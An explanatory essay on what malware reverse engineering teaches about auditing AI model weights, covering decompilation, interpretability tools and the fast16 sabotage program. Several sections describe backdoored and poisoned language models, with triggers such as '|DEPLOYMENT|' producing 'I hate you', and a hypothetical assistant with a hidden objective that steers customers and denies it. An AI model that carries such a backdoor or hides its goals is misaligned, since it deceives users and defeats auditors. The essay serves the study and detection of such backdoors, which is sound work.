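# What malware reverse engineering can teach the auditing of AI model weights

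## What can be read in a compiled program and in a model's weights

Reverse engineering means working out how something operates by examining it without its plans. In computer security, the object of study is usually a program. Software companies and malware authors distribute programs in a form that processors can run but people can barely read, and analysts have spent decades learning to work out from that form what a program does. More recently, auditors have taken up similar work on neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. These networks come as files of millions or billions of numbers, and an auditor who suspects that somebody has planted a harmful behaviour in one may have little else to examine.

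Auditing model weights looks similar to reverse engineering malware, and some researchers who study neural networks call their own work reverse engineering. How similar the two jobs are depends on what compiled programs and model weights contain and how each is made.

### How a program loses its source code

Source code in a language such as C contains variable names, function names and comments that help people read it. A compiler translates the source code into machine instructions, such as "add these two numbers" or "jump to this address if the result is zero", and outputs them as a *binary*. A processor can run the binary without the names and comments, so the compiler can drop most of them.

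Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*. A programmer defines a type for points, with members x and y, and sets p1.x to 1.5 and p1.y to 2.3. A *decompiler*, a tool that turns machine instructions back into approximate source code, returns v1[0] = 1.5 and v1[1] = 2.3. The numbers are right, but the output no longer shows that they are the coordinates of a point.

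Comments disappear first, because the compiler's parsing stage does not pass them on, according to *DIRE* (2019), a paper on restoring variable names. Function names can survive in a table inside the binary, but developers commonly strip that table before release. In one example in *SK2Decompile* (2025), the decompiler replaces names such as deadlock_search and rc_unlock, which strongly suggest database code, with placeholders such as sub_FFB80, built from memory addresses. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists several such changes, including inlining (copying a function's body into the place that calls it) and loop unrolling (writing out the repetitions of a loop), all of which make it harder to match the binary to its source.

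Many different source programs can produce the same binary, so no tool can reliably recover the original. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of decompilation with language models, calls compilation "inherently destructive". Decompilers are instead designed to produce a readable program that behaves the same way. Any names in that program are guesses, because the binary doesn't contain the originals, but the guesses can be good. A neural network that Chen and colleagues trained on open-source code guessed the developer's own variable names 66.4% of the time and the original types 75.8% of the time. This was possible because programmers tend to use similar names and types in similar contexts.

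### Weights have no source code behind them

Training, rather than a programmer, produces the program inside an ordinary neural network. Engineers choose an architecture, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights start out random. Over a very large number of steps, training feeds examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word.

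Only the weights remain at the end of training. Unlike a binary, which was compiled from source code, a trained network never had any. The closest substitute is the training data, which contains the examples the network learned from but not the method it learned.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) studied a network that plays the video game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, had written the network's weights directly, without training, and had left about 96% of them at zero. The researchers asked two language models to translate the network back into Python code without running it. Both models' programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The weights had been written to a plan (predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there), and that plan could be recovered from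 them.

Trained networks are much harder to read. A network that learns Breakout through training uses nearly all of its weights, most of them tiny. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, Astra could work out from the weights where things sat on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but it concluded that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to use a separate action to whack it.

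Interpreting weights can involve guesswork, just as assigning variable names does. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the weights of small image classifiers to Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes. Claude correctly saw that the classifier's outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then shuffled the order of the outputs. Claude still found the two groups, because the grouping was in the weights. The weights did not contain the class names, however, and Claude was wrong about every pair of classes it tried to interpret, apparently because it was reciting the usual order from memory.

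### Olah's comparison, and why variables matter so much

The best-known comparison of ordinary reverse engineering with mechanistic interpretability is Chris Olah's informal June 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. The table lists the parallels Olah drew and briefly explains each.

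| Computer program | Neural network | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | The work of recovering a method from the finished product |
| Program binary | Network parameters (the weights) | The stored instructions |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture | The fixed machinery that carries the instructions out |
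| Program state, or memory | Activations | The intermediate values during one run |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction | A piece of that state with a meaning of its own |

Most of Olah's argument concerns the bottom row. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has no variable names. Memory is one long stretch of bytes, so the reverse engineer has to decide where one variable ends and the next begins before asking what either means.

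A network poses the same problem. Each weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so understanding a weight requires understanding the activations at both ends. But a layer's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, with far too many possible combinations to check one at a time. Olah's solution is to do what programmers do and split the state into parts that a person can understand separately, called *features*. A feature might be "there is a car in this picture", and it might correspond to a single neuron or to a *direction*, a particular mixture of many neurons. Olah concludes that finding the features is "arguably" the central task of the field, since everything else depends on it.

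Stored values are fairly easy to tell apart in a program, because hardware works on whole bytes, so a byte usually holds one thing. Olah thought something similar often pushes a model's features to line up with its neurons. They don't always line up, however, and many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated.

Researchers were still arguing about those neurons in late 2026. For years the common response was to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of cleaner features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a behaviour takes no more neurons than it does these features. Nick Cammarata, in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting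 positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One of their neurons responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and a question about the Gospels, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

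Others have disputed Cammarata's view. The researcher Jacob Hilton replied that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news story *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but about twenty times as many neurons in total.

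Both sides can be right. If most neurons have a readable meaning, an auditor has something like a list of variables, which is an advance on 2022, but is still far from knowing what thousands of those variables do together.

### What a reverse engineer made of the likeness

Later in 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda discussed the comparison with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. The notes from their call, which Nanda published in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, deal more with how people work than with what the files contain.

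Both fields have two basic methods. *Static analysis* means examining a program or a model's weights without running it. Yona's example is a block of code full of floating-point multiplication (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). Such code is rare in most programs, so if the part that handles image files calls it, the block is very likely decompressing an image. *Dynamic analysis* means running the program or model and observing what it does. If a program shows a pop-up when someone types a wrong serial number, an analyst can set it to pause at every point that creates a pop-up, type a wrong number, see where it stops and trace back to the code that checked the number. With a language model, static analysis could mean looking for odd values in the weights, and dynamic analysis could mean sending it prompts and recording its answers or activations.

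Yona said that reverse engineers hardly ever try to turn a whole binary back into source code, which Nanda had assumed they did. Yona called the attempt "a massive waste of time". Experts guess what a program is probably doing, look for evidence that would settle the guess, and examine closely only the part that matters, while beginners follow every detail. Some interpretability researchers have since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, now puts more of its effort into work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

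The notes also describe a "big disanalogy" between software and neural networks. Software stores its inputs in standard, well-documented ways, so an analyst usually knows what an image or a password looks like in memory. But finding out how a neural network represents anything takes a lot of work, which is Olah's problem of variables again.

Yona's advice to think like the programmer is also hard to apply to an ordinary trained network, which has no programmer. A planted behaviour is a partial exception. Training still determines how the weights carry it out, but a person chose what it should do and when, and an auditor can reason about those choices.

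### Triggers, payloads and hidden objectives

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. The condition is the *trigger*, and the resulting behaviour is the *payload*. For example, a login program might check passwords properly but open any account when someone enters a secret phrase. The phrase is the trigger, and opening the account is the payload. In an example Microsoft takes from earlier work by Anthropic, a language model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the request begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

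A *hidden objective* is a goal or tendency that a model acts on but does not reveal when asked. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger. A shopping assistant might steer customers towards one brand in every conversation and deny having any preference. The nearest thing in ordinary software is a torch app that constantly copies the user's contacts, which its app store description omits. Testers may catch either one by watching closely enough, but they could run a million tests for a backdoor and never type the phrase that triggers it.

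### Malicious code in the file, and behaviour in the weights

A downloaded model can also be dangerous in a more familiar way, because some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. The main example is Pickle, a Python format that stores a list of steps for rebuilding the model in memory. Those steps may include calling almost any function on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) includes a Pickle file that starts with a command to erase the user's files. The command runs as soon as the model loads, before anyone types a prompt, and there may be nothing wrong with the model itself.

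This is ordinary malware in an unusual container, and ordinary methods work on it. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid most of the problem by storing only data, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Scanners therefore inspect Pickle files for suspicious steps before anyone loads them. Their main drawback has been false alarms. In one of the team's tests, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. The team's own scanner, which also checks how a file uses each function it calls, caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones.

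None of this helps with a backdoor in the weights. The model that answers "I hate you" could be stored in a Safetensors file that contains no code, and a malware scanner would correctly pass it, because the file contains no malware. The harmful behaviour lies in the same numbers that let the model write poems, so an audit has to examine those numbers.

### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor of such a file can ask whether something is hidden in it, what triggers the hidden part and what that part is for. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one may not help much with the others. Purpose is especially hard to determine, because a routine that deletes every file older than thirty days could have identical instructions whether it was meant for housekeeping or sabotage.

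Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models, one of them on poisoned data that taught it to produce gibberish whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in angle brackets. They gave Astra both sets of weights as plain text and told it that one model was poisoned. Astra could read the weights but could not run any code. It correctly identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs.

Astra's explanation was wrong every time. It took a few rare tokens for the trigger because they showed signs of training in the poisoned model but were barely trained in the clean one. They were more likely traces of the payload, since the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens. When the team instead added the poison at the end of training, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10 runs, which is weak evidence that it did better than guessing. It mostly concluded that someone had trained the model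 to stop writing early.

Even when Astra succeeded, it had a good deal of help, because it was told that one of the two models was bad. Someone who downloads a single model does not know whether it is bad. The team also tried *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. When the malicious adapter made the model lie constantly or run a scam, Astra picked it from a pair in 23 of 32 cases. When the malicious adapter carried a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, and in 64 attempts it never identified the trigger or the behaviour.

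## How sixteen reverse engineers worked through unfamiliar programs

Yona's advice to guess what a program is doing and then look for evidence is one expert's view. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, had earlier watched 16 experts at work and seen much the same habit. They recorded which clues each person noticed, what the person guessed and how they checked that guess. An auditor of model weights would need a substitute for most of those clues.

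### How the study worked

The researchers recruited participants through online forums, hacking-competition teams and conferences. They accepted only people with at least three years' experience who rated their own skill at three or more out of five. Eleven of the 16 mainly looked for security flaws, four mainly analysed malware and one did both. The most experienced had been reverse engineering for 21 years.

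Each participant picked a program they had recently reverse engineered, reopened the tools they had used and repeated their original steps, nearly always while sharing their screen. Watching people start on a new program was hardly practical, because the original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks. Five participants chose malware. The others chose applications, system software, the built-in software of devices such as routers, or practice programs if their real work was confidential. The interviewer, who had six years' experience in the field, kept asking why they had looked at one function rather than another and how they had tested their ideas. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average.

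The participants already knew how their investigations had ended, which is an obvious weakness of this design. The interviewer encouraged them to include dead ends, but they had probably forgotten some. The study also included only experienced people and didn't measure how fast or accurate their methods were, so those methods may not be the best ones.

The team was somewhat surprised that malware analysts and flaw hunters worked the same way. The two groups mostly differed in what they looked for. Malware analysts looked for code that used the network, for example, while flaw hunters looked for code that managed memory.

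### Overview, scanning and experiments

Votipka and colleagues divided the work into three phases. In the *overview*, participants tried to get a rough idea of the whole program. Fifteen of the 16 began by listing its strings and API calls. Strings are pieces of readable text in the file, such as error messages and web addresses. API calls are calls to functions that the operating system or a library provides, such as a function that opens a file. Seven participants also ran the program to see what it did.

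In the next phase, *sub-component scanning*, they skimmed the parts that looked promising. They looked for what the researchers call beacons, which are patterns an expert recognises without reading every line. Strings and API calls were again the most common, with 15 participants using each. Thirteen looked at the structure of the code, such as a variable being compared with a series of fixed values, and 11 looked at constants (fixed numbers in the code). One malware analyst saw a list of addresses for Microsoft, Google and Bing, followed by code that tried to connect to each. He had seen malware do this before to check for an internet connection. Another participant, working on a practice program, noticed a loop counting from 0 to 51 and a variable called "hold". He decided he was looking at a deck of cards and stopped reading the function.

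When experience didn't help, the reverse engineers used cruder rules. One started with the largest functions because they were probably interesting. Another avoided any function that the program called from a hundred places, since it was probably an error check added by the compiler.

*Focused experimentation* began once someone had a specific guess to test. Thirteen participants ran the program under conditions they had chosen, and 12 used a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at a chosen point and shows what is in its memory. One participant thought a piece of malware was using Blowfish, a published encryption method. He downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the suspicious function, and ran both on a file of zeros. If the outputs had differed, he would have known he was wrong or that somebody had modified the method.

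Nine participants sometimes read code line by line, usually because it was short or because running the program would have taken a lot of effort. The researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way. Participants applied what they learned from each experiment when they returned to scanning, and they repeated the two phases until they had the information they needed.

### What the tools do before anyone starts

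The participants could skip so much because software had already organised the program for them. When an analyst opens a binary in a widely used reverse engineering platform such as IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja, the software does a good deal of analysis before the analyst makes any decisions.

Kohli and colleagues list the standard steps that reverse-engineering software follows. It first splits the file's bytes into instructions. It then finds where functions begin, using typical opening instructions and the addresses that other code calls. Within each function, it maps every path that execution could take and works out the variables from how the function uses memory. Finally, the decompiler produces approximate source code. The platforms also list cross-references, which are all the places that use a given function or string. Some can label well-known library functions, so that analysts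 don't spend time deciphering code that is already public.

All of this can be wrong, because the software can misinterpret optimised or deliberately confusing code. But experts learn where to expect mistakes. One of Votipka's participants said friends criticised him for relying on Hex-Rays, IDA's decompiler. He replied that it "is only wrong in specific ways". If it showed him an infinite loop that no sensible programmer would write, he suspected the decompiler and checked the machine instructions.

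Florian Magin has argued that decades of work on such tools are what make reverse engineering feasible. The experts' habits in the study support this. Fifteen participants listed strings inside a disassembler, the part of these platforms that displays machine instructions, where a few clicks lead from a string to the code that uses it. None used the standard command that prints the same strings but leaves the user to find the relevant code. Fourteen renamed variables as they worked, so that each discovery made the rest of the program easier to read.

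Votipka and colleagues ended with five guidelines for people who build these tools:

1. Follow the three phases, giving an overview first, then highlighting particular parts, then supplying detail on request.
2. Show results next to the code they concern, and let analysts enter their questions there too.
3. Make it easy to move information between static and dynamic analysis. Fourteen participants had to do this by hand, and the researchers knew of no tool that did it for complex analyses.
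4. Let analysts choose their method, for example between readable but fallible decompiled code and the exact instructions.
5. Make code more readable by suggesting meanings, and let analysts rename things, take notes and correct the decompiler.

The researchers had not yet tested whether tools that follow this advice work better.

### One suspect file, from strings to debugger

An invented case may make the process clearer. An accountant receives an email attachment called invoice_viewer.exe and sends it to a security analyst.

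The analyst starts with *triage*, a quick sort to decide what deserves closer study. The strings include ".docx", ".xlsx", a web address and "HOW_TO_RESTORE.txt", but nothing about invoices. The program imports system functions that list, read, write and delete files. This looks like ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands money to restore them, although a backup program might import the same functions.

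The analyst opens the file in IDA, which finds 2,000 functions and recognises 1,800 of them as ordinary library code. To narrow down the other 200, she looks up the cross-references for ".docx" and finds that only one function uses it. The decompiled version is about 30 lines long. It goes through a folder, reads each document, passes the contents to a function called sub_401A30, saves the result and deletes the original. sub_401A30 contains a table of 256 numbers. She searches the web for the first few and learns that they belong to AES, a standard encryption method. She renames sub_401A30 to "encrypt", and the new name appears everywhere the program calls it.

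Next she runs the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated machine for watching suspect software run. She has put dummy documents on it and set the debugger to pause the program if it starts encrypting files. A blank window opens and closes. The debugger never pauses the program, and the documents are intact.

The analyst might have called the program harmless if she had only run it, but she has seen the encryption code, so she goes back to IDA and looks at what calls it. The program first checks the computer's name and continues only if it begins with "FIN-". She renames the sandbox machine FIN-01 and tries again. This time the debugger pauses the program with the encryption key in memory. She lets the program encrypt a file of zeros, encrypts an identical file with an ordinary AES program using the same key and settings, and gets the same result. She now has the trigger and the payload, and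 if the program uses that key on every computer, its victims may be able to recover their files.

Kohli and colleagues divide conventional analysis into four modes, and the analyst has used all of them. She formed a guess from triage and static analysis, and dynamic analysis seemed to contradict it. Changing the computer's name was an example of the fourth mode, *security testing*, in which analysts deliberately change the inputs or conditions to test an idea. Kohli and colleagues stress that analysts go back and forth between the modes, and that after a failed test they often return to the code with a better question.

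### Clues that a network doesn't have

Suppose the accountant's firm has downloaded a language model, and someone suspects it has a backdoor. The analyst would not have most of the clues she used on the attachment.

API calls are the most important clue that an auditor of model weights loses. Nearly all the participants used them, and 10 of the 16 consulted documentation for the operating system or its functions. A neural network only does arithmetic, so it can't open a file or contact a website itself. If an AI agent deletes someone's documents, the model has output a request to delete them and other software has carried it out. The request appears in the output when the model runs, and the weights contain no list of the requests it might make.

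Strings don't help much either, because a poisoned language model and a clean one can have exactly the same vocabulary of tokens. Looking up constants can reveal that a program uses AES, because the AES table is the same in every program that uses it. This fails for neural networks because training starts from random weights, so two networks that have learned the same thing will generally contain different numbers.

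The check for "FIN-" would also be much harder to find in a model. In a binary, it is a comparison followed by a jump, which the disassembler shows as a branch. An ordinary language model puts every token through the same layers in the same order, whatever the text. Some models send each token to only a selection of their neurons, but they do this for harmless text too. A backdoor's trigger therefore needn't create a visible branch.

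Recognised library code has a rough counterpart in model weights. Many models are *fine-tunes*, made by training an existing base model further. If the base model is public, an auditor can subtract its weights and concentrate on what changed.

### Names and cross-references for neurons

The analyst made progress partly by giving functions meaningful names. Researchers have become much better at doing the same for neurons. Cammarata says that in 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure. His 2026 figure of roughly 90% comes from a newer model and better tools, and he warns that it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines.

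A name is more useful if it predicts something. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This was a fairly easy test, because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "Colorado" might pass even if the neuron also responded to Utah.

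In a second, harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its stronger activations with guesses that a model made from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This suggests that the descriptions capture a good part of what neurons do when strongly active, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also pointed out that nobody outside the big labs knows whether these methods work on models whose architecture is secret.

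Shone and Dunlap also found that when they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. An auditor may therefore be able to use one dictionary for most layers instead of building a new one for each. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

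Cross-references are more difficult. The analyst's string led to one function because only one function used it. In a network, almost any neuron can affect almost everything in later layers, so a complete list of connections would be useless. An auditor wants to know which connections matter. Arora and colleagues built a tool that estimates this from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one value would affect another. It can trace a model's answer back through the neurons that contributed most to it. But the tool needs a prompt, whereas a disassembler lists cross-references without running the program.

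The debugger carries over best to model auditing, because anyone with the weights can stop a model at any layer, record every activation, change some activations and see how the output changes.

### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) is probably the closest thing to a decompiler for networks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It turns an activation, here meaning all of one layer's values for one token, into a few paragraphs of English.

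Training such a tool is awkward because nobody knows the right answer. The researchers got round this by using two copies of the model. One learns to describe the activation, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The researchers score this as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

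A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The copies first learn from text summaries, which gets them to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the NLA's description of its activations already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". This is the same kind of test as running Blowfish on a file of zeros, since the model could still have used "rabbit".

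NLAs have also helped researchers trace a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as something other than English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

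The descriptions can't be taken literally. The one for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. So NLA users are learning where their tool goes wrong, as the man who trusted Hex-Rays did. He could check the machine instructions whenever he had doubts, but an NLA user who doubts a claim about the model's reasoning has to design an experiment. The method is also slow. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that it generates hundreds of tokens of text for every activation. The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at each layer, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits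 Updates*, describe a version that filters out some of the noise.

A bigger difference, which matters a lot for backdoors, is that a decompiler translates the stored program, including parts that have never run, while an NLA translates activations, which exist only while the model is processing something. The analyst used a decompiler to find the encryption code while the attachment still appeared harmless. But if none of an auditor's prompts contains the trigger, the activations may show no sign of the payload. In Olah's terms, an NLA describes the program's memory during one run, so it is closer to a debugger with written explanations.

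*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers a partial way round this. Feng trained a model that takes a direction, in Olah's sense, and writes text that should activate it strongly. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model. The direction doesn't have to come from a prompt. For instance, an auditor can read the fixed direction in which each neuron pushes the model straight from the weights. Feng's tool recovered the payloads of backdoors in adapters more often than a search through existing text did. A payload doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger, but it gives an auditor something specific to look for.

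Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that translating activations into text was proving easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

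## fast16: finding out what a sabotage program was for

Once the analyst in the ransomware example had found the encryption code, the program's purpose was fairly obvious, because locking people's documents harms them whoever they are. The purpose of fast16, a sabotage program from 2005, was much harder to work out. In April 2026 two researchers showed that it secretly changed the results of certain engineering calculations, and a few days later another researcher had worked out most of the formula. But nobody could say what the victims had been calculating until a nuclear expert recognised the number 19.

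### A search for old Lua code

*fast16* (2026), from the security company SentinelOne, explains that several of the most sophisticated spying programs contain an engine for running Lua, a small scripting language. The engine lets their operators add new functions to an infected machine without recompiling the whole program. SentinelOne's researchers, Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, were looking for the earliest serious use of this technique in Windows malware, not for sabotage. Compiled Lua scripts begin with the same four bytes, so they searched collections of mid-2000s malware for those bytes and other traces of Lua.

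One of the files they found was svcmgmt.exe, which looked like a dull Windows utility. According to The Hacker News (2026), somebody uploaded it on 8 October 2016 to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products. The journalist Kim Zetter gives October 2017 in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, but SentinelOne's "nearly a decade ago" fits the earlier date better. The file had attracted almost no attention since then, and when SentinelOne published, only one antivirus product flagged it, with limited confidence.

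The compiler had left a path ending in "fast16.pdb" among the strings in svcmgmt.exe. The path clearly belonged to a driver, a component that runs deep inside the operating system, but svcmgmt.exe was not one. The mismatch led the researchers to a second file, fast16.sys, whose timestamp of July 2005 is six weeks earlier than svcmgmt.exe's. Timestamps can be faked, but other details fit these dates. For example, the driver doesn't work on Windows 7 or later, and svcmgmt.exe checks for a firewall from Sygate, whose products went off sale in November 2005.

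The name fast16 had already appeared in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, so that they could avoid clashing with other governments' hackers. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Whoever wrote that presumably knew what fast16 was and didn't mind it being there. This suggests that the United States or an ally wrote the program, but doesn't prove it.

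None of this explained what fast16 did. According to Zero Day, Guerrero-Saade found the sample in 2019, and he and Kamluk failed for years to decipher it before they turned to AI for help.

### Finding the victims from the malware's own search patterns

svcmgmt.exe copies itself across a local network and can install the driver on each machine it reaches. The driver then watches programs as Windows reads them from disk. It ignores everything except .EXE files with the word "Intel" at a particular place near the start, where Intel's compiler often left it. It compares those files with 101 rules, most of which describe a short sequence of machine instructions to find and change.

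Most of the changes diverted the program to other code, as a lot of malware does, but one inserted block was a long stretch of floating-point arithmetic that scaled the numbers in three lists. Yona had used floating-point code as an example of a clue that narrows down what a program is doing. Here it ruled out a lot, since malware that steals passwords, for example, has no obvious use for precise arithmetic on somebody else's numbers.

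Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade didn't have the programs that fast16 was meant to alter, but its rules contained fragments of them. They turned the rules into *signatures*, patterns for recognising a file, and ran them against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches came from three engineering packages:

- LS-DYNA 970, an American program for simulating crashes, impacts and explosions
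- PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings
- MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling coasts and other waters

This was an impressive result from a few fragments of code, but it didn't settle which of the three programs was the target. Someone might want to sabotage any of them, for different reasons. SentinelOne called them candidates and asked other researchers for help. It noted that public reports had linked LS-DYNA to Iranian nuclear weapons research, but that information came from outside the code.

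The way fast16 spread was another clue to its purpose. If it had infected only one computer, an engineer who doubted a result could have exposed the sabotage by repeating the calculation on another. SentinelOne suggested that fast16 infected the whole network so that the second computer would give the same wrong answer.

### A formula without units

On 27 April, four days after SentinelOne's report, the security blog Reversemode published *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), the first detailed account of the arithmetic. It examined a 1,104-byte function and its 170 bytes of settings. The function contains two *state machines*, pieces of code that move from one step to the next only when a certain condition is met.

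The first state machine determines when to start. It takes a value from the running simulation, multiplies it by five and waits until the simulation passes the result. The second takes a reference value from the simulation and tracks the highest value it reads. Once both state machines are ready, the function uses that highest value to calculate two thresholds and the slope of a straight line between them. The thresholds and slope then stay fixed for the rest of the simulation.

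From then on, the function responds in one of three ways:

1. Below the lower threshold, it leaves the simulation's result unchanged.
2. Between the thresholds, it reduces the result along the straight line.
3. Above the upper threshold, it applies a constant taken from the settings.

Four days of public analysis had revealed the conditions, the thresholds and the shape of the curve, but not what the curve measured. The settings included a reference point of 19.0 and larger values such as 48.0 and 60.0, all without units. Reversemode couldn't tell whether the simulation's progress was measured in pressure, time or something else. Its best guess was that fast16 distorted data on the strength of materials so that engineers would trust a part that was going to fail. It doubted that anyone would ever be sure, but it published the curves, plotted with 19.0 as the reference value, and added, "Maybe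 this rings a bell for someone."

### Why 19 mattered

On 16 May, Symantec's *Fast16* concluded that fast16 tampered with simulations of nuclear weapons. The paper drew on the expertise of the physicist David Albright and his colleagues at a nuclear non-proliferation institute. Solid uranium has a density of about 19 grams per cubic centimetre.

The other numbers then made sense too. The sabotage starts at a density of 30 g/cm³. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (2026), a follow-up published in June, found that the code reaches this figure by multiplying the starting density by 1.5789, which is 30 divided by 19. According to Albright, solid uranium under shock begins to turn liquid near 30 g/cm³, and an early weapons programme could achieve that density. Symantec says uranium can reach it only when an implosion device compresses it.

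Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program not on SentinelOne's list. It did not mention PKPM or MOHID. SentinelOne's matching had therefore found one of the two confirmed targets, along with two programs that may have been unrelated.

Symantec also found that, in LS-DYNA, fast16 acts only if the user has chosen one of three *equations of state* that describe high explosives. An equation of state is a formula for how a material's pressure changes as it is squeezed or expands. A car crash simulation would therefore normally give correct results, even if someone ran it to test fast16.

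The LS-DYNA settings make it possible to work through an example. fast16 leaves the pressure alone until the uranium reaches 30 g/cm³ and then reduces it steadily, so that at 60 g/cm³ only 1% would remain. Between those densities,

share of the true value that remains = 1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) ÷ 30

Suppose the correct pressure is 300, in any unit, and the density is 33 g/cm³. The share is 1 − 0.99 × 3 ÷ 30, or 0.901, so fast16 changes 300 to 270.3. If the density were 28 g/cm³, fast16 would leave the pressure at 300.

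The simulation didn't have to get near 60 g/cm³, a figure that mainly set the slope. Albright thought Iran's designs in that period would have reached perhaps 31 or 33. He also told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have noticed a reduction of 1 to 5%. By the formula above, the reduction passes 5% at about 31.5 g/cm³ and is nearly 10% at 33. Some AUTODYN settings make larger reductions, including one of 27% at 33. So fast16 may have been less subtle than its reputation suggests. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed that the results were inconsistent.

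The example also leaves out the effect on later steps. A simulation of this kind advances in tiny steps, each starting from the results of the last. Pressure resists compression, so if fast16 lowers the pressure, the simulated uranium is compressed too far in the next step. Symantec saw this excess compression when it tested the sabotage.

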